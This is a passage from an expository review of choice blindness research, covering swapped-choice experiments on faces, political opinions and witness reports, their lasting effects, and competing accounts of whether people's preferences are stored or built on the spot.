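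The computer recorded each choice before the swap, so participants who missed the swap had still given their real preference. The result therefore does not show that 91% of such ratings are wrong. Companies collect the choice and do not secretly reverse it, so the swap corrupted nothing they would use. Wu nevertheless writes that people who notice a swap and say nothing "produce the same corrupted training signal" as people who miss it.

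Wu also found that participants agreed with the preferences already recorded for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on these ratings. Some of the replies may have been about equally good, or some participants may have been careless. Either would also help explain why so many people accepted the swap and gave a reason that would fit any reply.

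### Helping people remember their choice

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson had argued that people in their experiments gave wrong reasons because the researchers asked too late. Johansson notes that the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who had people think aloud as they solved problems, trusted reports given right after a decision that took less than five to ten seconds. People in the face experiments explained their choices within seconds and still gave false reasons, which Johansson takes as a challenge to this view. However, they were explaining a face they had not chosen, which is poor evidence of how well they could have explained their actual choice.

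Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped the participant go back over the moment of choosing and describe it in detail. With this help, participants detected about 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they make a decision, but can become aware of it with guidance.

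The experiment shows that people can remember a choice much better than the usual detection rates suggest. It is weaker evidence that they discovered why they made it. To detect a swap, a participant only has to remember which face she chose, and discussing the choice with an interviewer would strengthen that memory even if she was wrong about her reasons. Researchers could separate the two effects by having other participants describe the chosen face for the same length of time without discussing the decision.

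### Going easy on one's own arguments

People can be satisfied with their own reasons even when those reasons aren't very good. In *The selective laziness of reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people solve reasoning problems and write an argument for each answer. The participants then judged arguments they believed other people had written. For one problem, the researchers showed participants an answer they hadn't given as if it were their own, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's.

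Some participants recognised the argument as their own. Among those who didn't, 56% rejected it in one experiment and 58% in another. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer, so they were not just dismissing anything that came from a stranger. Trouche and colleagues conclude that people examine other people's arguments more carefully than their own.

This may be why people don't challenge the vague or borrowed reasons they give for a swapped choice. Someone who says "she has nice eyes" might find that explanation weak if it came from somebody else. But the participants in the experiment believed both that a stranger had written the argument and that they had given a different answer. Some may have rejected the argument because it contradicted the answer they now thought was theirs.

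### How people recognise an act as their own

Moore and Haggard argued that people are reliable about what they do, if not about why they do it. Moore later worked with the Lund group on the cursor study by Vogel and colleagues, which tests this claim. According to a common theory of agency, the brain compares the result of an action with the intended result, and the person feels that she caused it if the two match. If this is right, people should accept the face they wanted, however it reached them.

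In the cursor study, when the computer had forced the cursor to the wrong side, participants rejected the face they wanted in 59% of trials. This was an understandable mistake, because if two cards are face down and the cursor lands on the wrong one, the face underneath should be the wrong one too.

Vogel and colleagues suggest two reasons the movement could count for more than the face. The brain may weigh each signal by how precise it is, and treat the feeling of a movement as more precise than the memory of a face. Or people may follow a simple rule, such as "if my cursor went to the wrong position, this cannot be my choice". Pushing the cursor off course by different amounts could help test these explanations. If people weigh the signals, they should reject more faces as the error becomes clearer, but if they follow a simple rule, rejections should jump as soon as they can notice the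 error. Mistaken judgements became faster during the experiment and correct ones slower, which fits a quick rule, but Vogel and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive.

People can also think they said one word when they said another. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of real-time speech exchange*, had participants name the colour in which a word was printed while they listened to their own voice through headphones. Occasionally, as a participant said one colour, the computer played a recording of her saying another. For example, she said "grey" but heard herself say "green". (The two words sound more alike in Swedish.) When the timing was close enough, participants failed to detect about two thirds of these exchanges. In 85% of the undetected cases, they experienced the inserted word as their own.

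Lind and colleagues argue that speakers often have no detailed plan of what they are about to say, and learn what they meant partly by listening. The experiment supports a more limited conclusion, because people expect to slip when naming colours, especially when the printed word names a different colour. A participant could have known that she meant to say "grey" and concluded that "green" had slipped out. She would still have been relying on what she heard to decide what she had said, but people may do this less in conversation, where a wrong word can make a sentence nonsensical.

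A study of skilled typists, which Vogel and colleagues discuss, shows that the body can register a person's real errors even when the person is wrong about which errors they made. The researchers secretly corrected some of the typists' mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into words they had typed correctly. The typists judged their work by what the screen showed, taking credit for the corrections and blaming themselves for the inserted mistakes. But their typing slowed down only after mistakes they had actually made.

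In both Lund experiments, people relied heavily on cues about how a word or face had come to them. Speakers usually accepted the wrong word when they heard it in their own voice at the right moment, and people usually rejected the right face when it followed a movement that had gone wrong. In the original card trick, the participant points where she meant to, and the experimenter slides her a card from that spot. Since nothing about the movement is wrong, she can notice the swap only by comparing the face on the card with the one she remembers, and she has little reason to check.

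## Does accepting a false answer change later opinions and memories?

When people accept a false answer as their own, their later answers tend to move towards it. In political surveys, part of this shift remained after a week. When people judged faces, the shift appeared within minutes but was gone about two weeks later. Witnesses to a filmed crime also changed their accounts to match altered versions of their answers, though it is less clear that their memories had changed.

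### Choosing between the same faces again

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, used the card trick on 40 people, mostly students, and then had them judge the faces again. As in the 2005 study, each participant saw 15 pairs of faces and explained six choices, three of which had been swapped. After each explanation, participants rated the face they were holding from 1 to 10, and then the other face. They then saw all 15 pairs again in a new order, without swaps, and chose the face they now preferred in each. Finally, they rated every face on its own.

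When participants chose again between pairs of faces for which they had explained their choice, they picked the face they had originally chosen 93.3% of the time if the experimenter had not swapped it and 56.6% of the time if he had. They detected a third of the swaps, either at the time or later, and repeated 82.5% of those choices, compared with 43.8% when they did not detect the swap.

The ratings also shifted after a swap. In the first ratings, participants scored the face they had chosen 1.49 points above the other when there was no swap, but 0.35 points below it when there was. By the final ratings, the chosen face was ahead again in swapped pairs, but only by 0.2 points, compared with 1.2 points in unswapped pairs. Most of this difference came from higher ratings of the face participants had originally rejected.

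Participants repeated their original choice after 35 of the 80 undetected swaps. A person who no longer preferred either face would do so about half the time, which suggests that the swaps mostly removed the original preference rather than reversing it.

Familiarity alone cannot explain why swaps change later choices. People tend to like things more as they become familiar, and a participant who explains a swapped choice spends extra time looking at the face she rejected. Johansson and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment with 40 new people. Half experienced swaps, this time without rating the faces. When they chose again, they repeated 83.3% of their unswapped choices and 61.6% of their swapped ones. The other half held one face from each pair for ten seconds, knowing whether they had chosen it. They repeated 78.3% of their original choices when they had held the rejected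 face and 88.3% when they had held the chosen one. Familiarity may therefore contribute, but a ten-point gap could be due to chance in a group this small.

### Why weak preferences can mislead

Someone who accepts a swap and later chooses the other option might have done so anyway, so the 43.8% may not measure the effect of accepting a swap. People are more likely to miss a swap if they barely preferred one option to the other, and weak preferences are also the most likely to change on their own.

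Suppose 100 people choose between two teas and receive the one they chose, while another 100 receive the one they didn't choose. In each group, 50 people have a firm preference and 50 have a weak one. The next day, people with firm preferences repeat their original choice 90% of the time and people with weak preferences 60% of the time, whether or not their tea was swapped. However, people with firm preferences notice 80% of the swaps, and people with weak preferences notice only 20%.

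| Invented example | Firm preference, same choice again | Weak preference, same choice again | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 75% |
| Swap missed | 9 of 10 | 24 of 40 | 66% |
| Swap caught | 36 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 84% |

The swap changed nobody's mind. Only 66% of the people who missed it made the same choice again, but that is because this group contains more people with weak preferences.

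Researchers can avoid the mistake by comparing missed swaps with equally weak preferences that were not swapped. In the example, both figures are then 60%. They can also compare everyone who had a swap, whether or not they noticed it, with everyone who had none, which gives 75% for both. This avoids having to measure how strong each preference was, but it makes any real effect of accepting a swap look smaller, because it includes people who noticed theirs.

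For decades, researchers made a closely related mistake when studying whether choosing something makes people like it more. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe the usual experiment, which dates from the 1950s. A participant rates a set of items, chooses between two that she rated equally, and then rates everything again. She usually rates the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, which psychologists took to be an effect of choosing.

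In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that ratings are imprecise, so a person may like one of two equally rated items slightly more than the other. She will tend to choose that item and to favour it in her second ratings, even if choosing it had no effect. To demonstrate this, Chen and Risen had people choose only after they had rated the items twice, and the ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart. Izuma and Murayama produced the same pattern in a computer simulation in which preferences never changed.

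*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes another source of bias. Some of the older studies excluded people who chose the item they had rated lower, who made up 21% of participants in the original experiment. This removed many people with weak preferences from the group that made a choice, but not from the control group, which only rated the items.

Choosing something probably does affect how much people like it, but less than psychologists had thought. Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that dealt with the problem and found an average effect (Cohen's *d*) of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review.

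In both kinds of research, the bias arises when researchers sort the results by something that depends on people's preferences, such as what they chose or whether they missed a swap. A card trick can avoid this because the experimenter decides which face a participant appears to have chosen. The main comparison by Johansson and colleagues, 93.3% against 56.6%, includes every swap, whether or not the participant noticed it. They also sorted the pairs by whether the experimenter had presented the left or the right face as the participant's choice, regardless of the real choice. Because the experimenter made the swaps at random, that side did not depend on the participant's preference. In the second round, participants still favoured the side that had been presented as theirs.

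Weak preferences cannot explain why participants repeated only 43.8% of their original choices after undetected swaps. They changed their minds about only eight of the 120 unswapped pairs they had explained. If they would have changed their minds about eight swapped pairs even without the swap, and all eight were among the 80 undetected swaps, they would still have repeated 90% of those choices.

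### A shift that faded

In the Singapore experiment by Taya and colleagues, participants chose one face from each of 20 pairs and then, about six minutes later, rated all 40 faces one at a time. Of the 32 participants, 25 rated the faces again online 9 to 29 days later. The table shows how much more attractive they rated the faces they had really chosen than those they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's own ratings (a measure of how widely those ratings varied).

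| What participants did with the pair | Minutes later | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a face | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chose a face and explained the choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Chose a face and explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a real choice strengthened the preference for a while, and explaining a swapped one weakened it. After about two weeks, the three figures were nearly the same. The averages include detected swaps, so they avoid the problem with weak preferences. Taya and colleagues tested only 25 people, so they could have missed a small lasting effect, but a large one is unlikely.

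After a few minutes, participants rated the rejected face above the chosen one in 23.8% of swapped pairs and 14.6% of unswapped pairs, a modest difference that could be due to chance.

Taya and colleagues suspect that the Lund procedure exaggerated the shift. Participants in Lund rated the "chosen" face first after each explanation, and they may have given the first face a higher number to save effort. These ratings could then have influenced the final ones. In Singapore, participants gave all their ratings in a separate task and in random order.

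This cannot be the whole explanation, because swaps also affected later choices in the Lund experiment without ratings. The gap between swapped and unswapped pairs was 22 percentage points there, compared with 37 points when participants had also rated the faces. The ratings may have strengthened the shift, though the two experiments involved different people. The Lund participants also saw the same two faces side by side again, which may have reminded them of the choice they thought they had made. Johansson and colleagues did not test anyone after the session ended, so their results do not conflict with the fading that Taya and colleagues found.

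Attitudes to risk may shift in a similar way. The 2011 chapter by Johansson, Hall and Chater describes an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical gambles, such as a 45% chance of losing £100 and a certain loss of £50. A computer then showed them their choices with some reversed, always against the person's usual attitude to risk. Very few people noticed the reversals, and participants were as satisfied with the reversed choices as with their real ones. When they went through the gambles again, their choices shifted towards the reversals. The chapter gives no figures for the size of this shift.

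### Political opinions a week later

In most political experiments, the researchers revealed the trick at the end. In the 2018 experiments, Strandberg and colleagues waited a week to do so. They asked 140 people at Lund University to rate 12 policy proposals on a tablet, such as moving responsibility for schools from local councils to the state. The tablet then displayed four of the answers again, two of which it had moved across the midpoint of the scale.

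Half of the participants read each answer aloud and said whether it meant they agreed. The other half also explained why they held that view. Anyone could press a button to change an answer. All participants filled in a paper survey a few minutes later and another about a week later, in which the same four proposals appeared among others. Strandberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 232 new people. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers in both experiments.

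The table shows how often people's later answers fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original ones. The last row combines the accepted and corrected answers in proportion to their numbers, and is not in the paper.

| Type of answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
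| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Unaltered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| All altered answers | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |

The top row exaggerates the effect because people were less sure from the start of the answers whose alteration they accepted. Their average confidence in those answers was 56 out of 100 in the first experiment and 58 in the second, compared with 70 and 77 for the answers they corrected. The fair comparison is between all the altered answers and the unaltered ones. A week later, 26% of the altered answers were on the opposite side in the first experiment, compared with 12% of the unaltered ones. In the second, it was 27% compared with 17%. The alterations therefore seem to have kept about 10% to 14% of the altered answers on the opposite side for a week.

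The average distances show a similar pattern. A few minutes after the alterations, altered answers had moved 12.8 millimetres further towards the false position than unaltered ones, on a 100-millimetre line. A week later, the difference was 4.6 millimetres, about a third of the original. In the second experiment, it fell from 12.1 to 7.3 millimetres, about three fifths of the original.

These results don't establish that political opinions are easier to change than preferences for faces, because the studies differed in other ways. Strandberg and colleagues tested many more people than Taya and colleagues, and they waited one week rather than two. A position on a policy is also easier to remember than a slight preference for one stranger's face. A participant who remembered saying that she opposed state control of schools might have repeated it to be consistent, without having changed her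 mind. The week's delay and the survey's new questions made this harder but did not rule it out.

The researchers also looked for people whose opinions were especially easy to shift. In the second experiment, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored higher corrected more of the alterations. But none of the measures tested, which were participants' scores, interest in politics and place on the left-right scale, clearly predicted how far their opinions moved.

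### Whether giving reasons makes the shift larger

Strandberg and colleagues conclude that when people accept a false answer, their opinions shift much further if they give reasons for it than if they only read it aloud. This difference appeared in both experiments, with a combined estimate of 9.8 millimetres and a plausible range of 3.4 to 16.1.

When the comparison includes every altered answer, the difference falls to about 3 millimetres in each experiment and could be due to chance. Some of the drop comes from including corrected answers, which hardly moved. But weak opinions may also have inflated the larger figure. People who gave reasons corrected more alterations (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second). If thinking aloud helped them catch changes to their firmer opinions, the opinions behind the answers they accepted would have been weaker on average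 than those in the other group. This explanation is uncertain, because the difference in corrections was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how strong and confident the original answers were.

In the second experiment, participants spent between 36 and 255 seconds on their explanations. When they accepted a false answer, the time they spent made no detectable difference to how far their opinion shifted, though longer explanations might be expected to cause larger shifts if producing arguments is what changes opinions. Participants who eventually corrected an answer did move slightly further towards the false position if they had taken longer. But their times included making the correction, so the slower ones may have been less sure what they thought.

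Giving reasons may well strengthen the shift, but it is not necessary. When people accepted a false answer they had only read aloud, their ratings still moved about 16 millimetres further than when they corrected one.

In all of these experiments, participants gave their answers before anyone interfered. In an Anthropic study of how AI affects people's decisions, the AI makes a recommendation before people reach their final decision. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, the study suggests that most people will switch to an AI's choice even after stating a preference of their own, and will then believe that they decided without being swayed. As in choice blindness, people misjudge where their final answer came from, but this is persuasion rather than choice blindness because the AI makes its recommendation openly and nobody misleads them about what they chose earlier.

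### Altered witness reports

People's memories of an event can change when they receive misleading information about it afterwards, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. The information usually comes from someone else, such as another witness, and it has more influence if the source seems reliable. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström made the misleading information appear to come from the witnesses themselves.

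Participants watched a four-minute film in which two men kidnap a young woman from a bus stop. They then marked how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses". The researchers used stickers to alter three of each participant's answers, then asked participants to describe what they had seen. Immediately afterwards, participants completed a second questionnaire about the film, mostly by choosing "Yes", "No" or "Don't know". The researchers altered answers to one set of three statements for half the participants and to a different set for the rest, so differences between the questions cannot explain the results.

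When participants had accepted an altered answer, their later answer moved in the direction of the alteration 68% of the time. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed in any direction. These figures exclude eight people who suspected tampering and two statements that proved ambiguous. The 68% includes cases where people became less certain without adopting the false version, because moving from "No" to "Don't know" counted as a change.

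The problem with weak preferences also affects this comparison, because memories can be weak too. A witness who barely noticed the older man's face is more likely to accept an altered answer about his glasses, and also more likely to answer differently the next time. Suppose that 19% of the altered answers would have changed anyway, and that all of these were among the 39% that participants accepted. About half of the accepted answers would then have changed even without the alteration. Even under this extreme assumption, 68% is still higher, so the alterations probably had some effect, but it may be much smaller than the gap between 19% and 68% suggests.

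Stille and colleagues describe two earlier online experiments by Cochran and colleagues (2016). Participants watched slides of a crime, reported what they remembered, and later saw their reports with some answers altered. In the experiment on details of the crime, their answers to the altered questions changed between the two tests, while their other answers did not. Stille and colleagues object that Cochran's team measured detection too loosely to show whether the change depended on missing the alteration. But comparing all altered answers with unaltered ones does not require separating out the people who noticed, so it avoids the selection problem in the kidnapping study.

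In Cochran's other experiment, participants picked a suspect from a set of photographs. Among those who did not notice that the researchers had changed their pick, 54% chose someone else the next time. Of these, 57% chose in line with the change, or about 31% of everyone who missed it. It is hard to say how much of this the false feedback caused without knowing how often equally unsure witnesses change their minds when nobody interferes.

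Sagana and colleagues found no such effect when they asked witnesses to a filmed crime to identify the culprits again 24 hours later. Only two of 37 people changed their pick, and neither chose the person the researchers had falsely presented as their original choice. But hardly anyone in those experiments had accepted a swap, so there was little chance for one to have a lasting effect.

A changed report also does not prove that the original memory is gone. In the kidnapping study, participants answered the second questionnaire right after defending the false answers, and some may have stuck to what they had just said. In the earlier experiment on ratings of faces, people who had accepted a false rating could usually come close to the real one after learning about the trick. Researchers could test witnesses the same way, by telling them that someone had altered their answers and then asking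 again whether the older man wore glasses.

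## What do the experiments show about how stable and accessible beliefs are?

When people accept a swapped answer in a choice blindness experiment, that is not direct evidence that their beliefs are unstable or that they don't know what they believe. These are different claims, though people tend to conclude one or the other from choice blindness.

### Three questions about a belief

Whether a person's opinion lasts, whether she can say what it is, and whether she can say what caused it are separate questions. A woman may have opposed government surveillance of email for ten years and state her view without hesitation, but have no idea that she picked it up from a teacher she admired. Her brother may change his mind about surveillance every month and report his current view correctly each time.

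A swapped trial tests only whether a participant notices that an answer presented as hers differs from the one she gave a few minutes earlier. To test whether her view lasted, experimenters have to ask her again later and compare her with people whose answers they didn't alter. To test whether she can say what her view is, they need evidence of it besides what she tells them, such as a petition she signed. Choice blindness experiments rarely collect such evidence.

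The trial comes closest to testing whether a participant knows what caused her choice, but the reasons she gives are still for a choice she never made.

There are four main accounts of what happens when someone accepts a swap. She may have had no settled answer to begin with. She may be working out her attitude from what she seems to have done. She may have changed her mind, or she may still hold her first view and have failed to check the answer she was shown.

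### Building an answer on the spot

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed two decades of research on decisions and concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already had. He compares many preferences to the calls of a baseball umpire in a joke, who says of pitches, "they ain't nothing till I call them".

His main evidence is an effect called preference reversal. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets such as this one, with each chip worth 25 cents:

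- The safer bet: an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot: a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets win nine chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the long shot.

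Someone with these preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she values the long shot at 12 chips and the safer bet at 8, but would rather have the safer bet. The experimenter sells her the long shot for 12 chips, lets her trade it for the safer bet, and buys the safer bet back for 8. She has lost four chips, and the experimenter can repeat the cycle.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the original experiments and designed new ones to address them, but the reversals persisted. Slovic and his colleagues later traced about 90% of the reversals to the difference between choosing a bet and pricing it. Being asked for a price seems to draw people's attention to the amounts of money, so they overvalue the bet with the big prize.

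If people build preferences in this way, a participant who accepts a swapped face may have leaned towards the other one only for a moment. Slovic restricts his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs and surgical treatments, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a voter's long-held opinion about taxes.

Participants in the Swedish election experiment corrected only about a fifth of their altered answers. In their 2011 chapter, Johansson and colleagues ask whether this means that only a fifth of the opinions were real preferences, or that real preferences can reverse within moments. They reject the question because they doubt that preferences are lasting states that determine what we choose.

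Nick Chater, who co-wrote the chapter, applies the idea to the whole mind in his book *The Mind Is Flat*. In one of his examples, summarised by Collins in *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, people who imagine a tiger feel that they have a complete picture of it, but when asked which way the stripes run on its legs, they make up the answer on the spot. Chater thinks we invent our beliefs and motives in much the same way. As Blackmore and Troscianko (2019) explain in their review, he wants to discard the idea of beliefs and fears hidden beneath the surface of the mind, and writes that "common-sense psychology isn't true".

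Tristan Bekinschtein (2018), reviewing Chater's book for Times Higher Education, liked the idea that we constantly improvise, but the claim that we have no desires, motives or fears bothered him. The tiger example doesn't show that we have none of these, since someone can make up an imagined tiger's stripes and still have a lasting fear of tigers.

### Inferring an attitude from one's own behaviour

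In 1972, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, much as an outsider would, especially when their inner feelings are weak or unclear. A woman who wonders whether she likes jazz might recall how often she plays it and conclude that she does. The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further and argues that people always have to interpret themselves to learn what they believe, although they have more evidence than an outsider, including their inner speech and mental images.

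On this account, the swapped card gives the participant false evidence about herself. She mistakenly believes she chose the face in her hand, so she reasonably concludes that she likes it. The Marketing Society's *The mind is flat*, a short article for marketers, applies the same idea to choices in general and says that the best guide to what people want now is what they think they chose before.

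Johansson and colleagues combine this account with the idea that people construct their preferences. They cite Dan Ariely and Michael Norton, who say people are "self-herding" when they look at their past choices, infer that they must have liked what they chose, and choose it again. Later choices are then consistent with the first, even if the first had a trivial cause.

The chapter also describes a good test of the idea, an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010). People rated holiday destinations, then chose between pairs of them that supposedly flashed on a screen too quickly to see. The screen actually showed only meaningless strings of letters. The researchers then showed each person two destinations she had rated equally, with one marked as her choice. When people rated the destinations again, they gave higher ratings to the ones they believed they had chosen.

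No preference could have guided these choices, so the belief "I chose this" was apparently enough to raise the rating. However, the participants had liked both destinations equally, and Bem would expect the effect to be strongest in that case. In a choice blindness experiment, the false evidence contradicts a choice the person really made.

### Changing one's mind without noticing

The philosopher Dominic Lopes suggested in 2014 that people's false belief about what they had chosen in the face experiment may have changed what they preferred. Similarly, a shopper might choose grapefruit jam, then taste cinnamon-apple believing it is the jam she chose, and come to prefer it. When she praises it, she is right about what she likes now but wrong to think she liked it better all along. *Choice blindness and the non-unitary nature of the human mind* (2011) makes a related point about self-deception.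 If I want to convince you that I have a preference, and the best way is to fool myself too, I may end up really having it.

Philosophers who favour this account argue that we should believe what people say they prefer unless we have a good reason not to. They don't think an earlier, different choice is a good enough reason, because people often change their minds in ordinary life without knowing why.

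This is a fair defence of what participants say about their present preferences, but many of them say why they chose the face, and they are wrong about that whatever they now prefer. The account also requires participants to change their minds before they start explaining, because those who come to like the face only by talking about it did not yet prefer it when they began. Nobody has measured preferences in the seconds between the swap and the explanation.

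### Keeping the preference but missing the mismatch

A participant who doesn't notice the swap may still remember and prefer the face she chose. The experimenter has asked her about the face in her hand, so she may look at it and find something to say without comparing it with the first.

Johansson describes choice blindness in his thesis as a failure to notice mismatches between what people want and what they get. This description is consistent with people still having their original preference, or at least having had one when they chose. But Johansson also argues that the results are a problem for anyone who thinks of beliefs, desires and intentions as things in the brain. He prefers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we attribute beliefs and desires to people, including ourselves, to predict and make sense of what they do.

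### What each account predicts

The table shows what we would expect from each account if it were the whole explanation. We inferred most of these predictions, because the accounts' defenders rarely state them. The last row summarises the findings.

| Account | Confidence in the false answer | Answering again when nothing was swapped | Identifying the real answer later | Attitudes after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
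| People build the answer when asked | as high as for real answers | varies with the wording and setting | poor, unless they remember giving it | shift, then vary with the setting |
| People infer their attitude from what they seem to have done | high if they have little else to go on | steady, because each choice is evidence for the next | poor until they learn of the trick | shift, then return when they learn of the trick |
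| People change their minds | as high as for real answers | steady | poor until they learn of the trick | shift, and may stay there even after they learn of the trick |
| People keep their preference but fail to compare | as high, or slightly lower if something feels wrong | steady | good whenever someone asks them to check | little or no shift |
| *What researchers found* | *usually as high, but lower in one large study* | *mostly steady* | *often good after people learned of the trick, poor in one surprise test* | *shift within minutes, and some of it can last a week* |

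None of these accounts fits people who notice a swap and say nothing (covert detection). Most studies count them together with people who missed the swap, which makes every column harder to interpret.

Participants' confidence provides little evidence for one account over another. Shoppers who missed a swap were as confident as anyone else. Argentine voters were slightly less confident in their altered answers, which might mean that their original opinions still had some effect, but there are simpler explanations.

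When nobody interferes, people mostly give the same answer again, both within a single session in the 2013 face study and a week later in the Swedish policy surveys. Explaining those answers may have made them firmer. But participants in Singapore chose some faces without explaining why, and about two weeks later they still rated them well above the ones they had rejected, even though the task had changed from choosing between two faces to rating them one at a time. This counts against the idea that people build each preference from scratch, though Slovic's gamblers show that changing the task can reverse a preference.

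The evidence on memory is harder to interpret because it depends on what people knew when they were tested. People who had accepted a false rating of a face, or had let a swapped colour photograph pass in Tübingen, often did well on later memory tests, but by then the researchers had revealed the trick. Johansson's thesis describes a different test, given straight after the last choice in some of the early computer experiments. Participants looked at all the pairs again, with no time limit, and tried to remember which picture in each they had preferred. When the pictures had been swapped, they tended to pick the one they had originally rejected.

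The test gave people every opportunity to compare the false result with their own preference, which is a problem for the idea that they keep the preference and just fail to compare. The results fit better with the idea that people rely on what they seem to have done. As long as they trust the false result, it seems to them good evidence of what they chose, but once they learn that it is false, they have to rely on memory. The difference could also come from the materials, because the early experiments asked people to choose between two pictures, and remembering a rating is a different task.

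The later shift in attitudes is the best evidence that accepting a swap involves more than failing to check. A week later, participants were more likely to have switched sides on policy questions where their answers had been altered than on those where they hadn't. If they had only overlooked the swap, they should have gone back to their original answers.

These results don't show whether people had changed their minds or been misled about what they thought. To find out, researchers could reveal the trick to half of the participants and then ask everyone for their current opinion. Once told, people who had only been misled should return to their original view, while those who had changed their minds might keep the new one.

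The accounts may also describe different stages of the same event. A participant first fails to compare the result with her choice, then treats the result as evidence of what she likes, and may come to like it more after defending it. This sequence would explain why people accept swaps and why their attitudes shift afterwards, even if they had a preference at the start.

### Did they ever hold the first opinion?

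Some people who defended a reversed answer may never have held the original opinion. It is tempting to conclude that none of them did:

1. She accepted the reversed answer and argued for it.
2. Anyone who really held the original opinion would have rejected the reversed answer.
3. Therefore, she never really held the original opinion.

The experiments show that the first statement is true of many people. They do not establish the second, which is an extra premise, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A person can hold an opinion and still overlook a change to her answer, or assume that she marked the wrong box. She may also have held the opinion until the swap changed her mind.

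Participants caught most swaps when Petitmengin and colleagues had an interviewer guide them back through their choice. The interview came after participants had chosen, so it cannot have created the preference that guided the choice. Whether someone accepts a swap therefore depends on more than whether they had a preference.

In the cursor experiment in Lund, people often rejected the face they had really chosen. This doesn't show that they had never preferred it, because the cursor had misled them about what they had done. A swapped card can mislead people in the same way, so accepting a face they didn't choose doesn't show that they never preferred the one they did.

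The steadiness of unswapped answers counts against a more general version of the argument, that people have no lasting opinions and only make up answers when asked. If nothing lasting guided their answers, far more of their policy answers should have crossed the midpoint within a week than did.

The experiments also show limits to which opinions people will accept as their own. People corrected most reversals of their most extreme moral answers, and the voters in Buenos Aires stuck to their candidates. But people can catch a change to an opinion they formed two minutes earlier, so detecting a change does not prove that the opinion is long-standing. Caring about a subject does not reliably help people catch reversals either. In the Swedish park, politically active people were better at catching reversals on current issues than on abstract principles, but political activity made no difference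 to detection in the later policy surveys.

In research on romantic relationships that did not involve choice blindness, Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found that people who listed reasons for how their relationship was going changed their assessment of it, even though nobody had given them false information. In a follow-up, people who had not analysed their reasons predicted the future of the relationship better than those who had. This suggests that people already had an attitude with some bearing on what they would do, and that searching for reasons obscured it.

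Even Johansson and colleagues accept that some preferences are fixed. Their chapter opens with a sketch in which the comedian Eddie Izzard plays an inquisitor who offers heretics a choice between cake and death. They write that no psychological trick could change people's preference for cake.

### The constructionist reply

Someone who thinks people construct their attitudes can reply that an answer can stay the same without being stored. A person asked for 17 times 6 on Monday and again on Friday will say 102 both times, although she probably worked it out afresh. A voter asked about petrol taxes could likewise build the same answer each time from the same memories, habits and loyalties. Open Road Media, which publishes *The Mind Is Flat*, summarises Chater's view as the claim that the brain generates behaviour in the moment from past experience.

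People may also try to be consistent with what they remember saying. Johansson and colleagues describe research in which people paid to avoid pain. Participants reliably paid more to avoid the worse of two pains, but the amount depended on how much cash they had and what they were comparing the pain with. The same person might pay 20p to avoid a pain and 40p to avoid the same pain a few minutes later. The chapter suggests that people have little idea how to put a price on pain but want to be consistent. An observer who saw only one part of the experiment could mistake this consistency for a fixed set of values.

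Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, similarly criticizes economists who treat context effects as distortions of a hidden "true" preference. He argues that psychology gives them no reason to suppose that each person has an inner rational agent whose preferences never depend on context. The same objection applies to assuming that a participant's first answer must have been her true one, since a different question might have produced a different first answer.

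The reply counts against the idea that every opinion is a sentence stored in the head. It also makes the constructionist view harder to test, because that view can now explain both changed and unchanged answers. To avoid this, constructionists would have to say in advance which memories and cues people use to build an answer, and which changes of setting would alter it. Slovic and Lichtenstein did this when they predicted that asking people to price the bets would favour the long shot. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated these reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, learned the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. People can apparently build stable preferences when they have enough practice and a reason to be consistent.

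The reply also narrows the disagreement. If a voter would come up with the same answer in almost any setting and would act on it, many philosophers would say she believes it, whether or not her brain stores it.

### Neither believing nor failing to believe

There may not always be a yes or no answer to whether someone really believed something. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that it is sometimes not quite right to say either that a person believes something or that she doesn't.

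In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel develops the idea with invented characters. Juliet, a philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when a black student makes a clever comment than when another student does. Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed, but drives towards it on each of the next two mornings.

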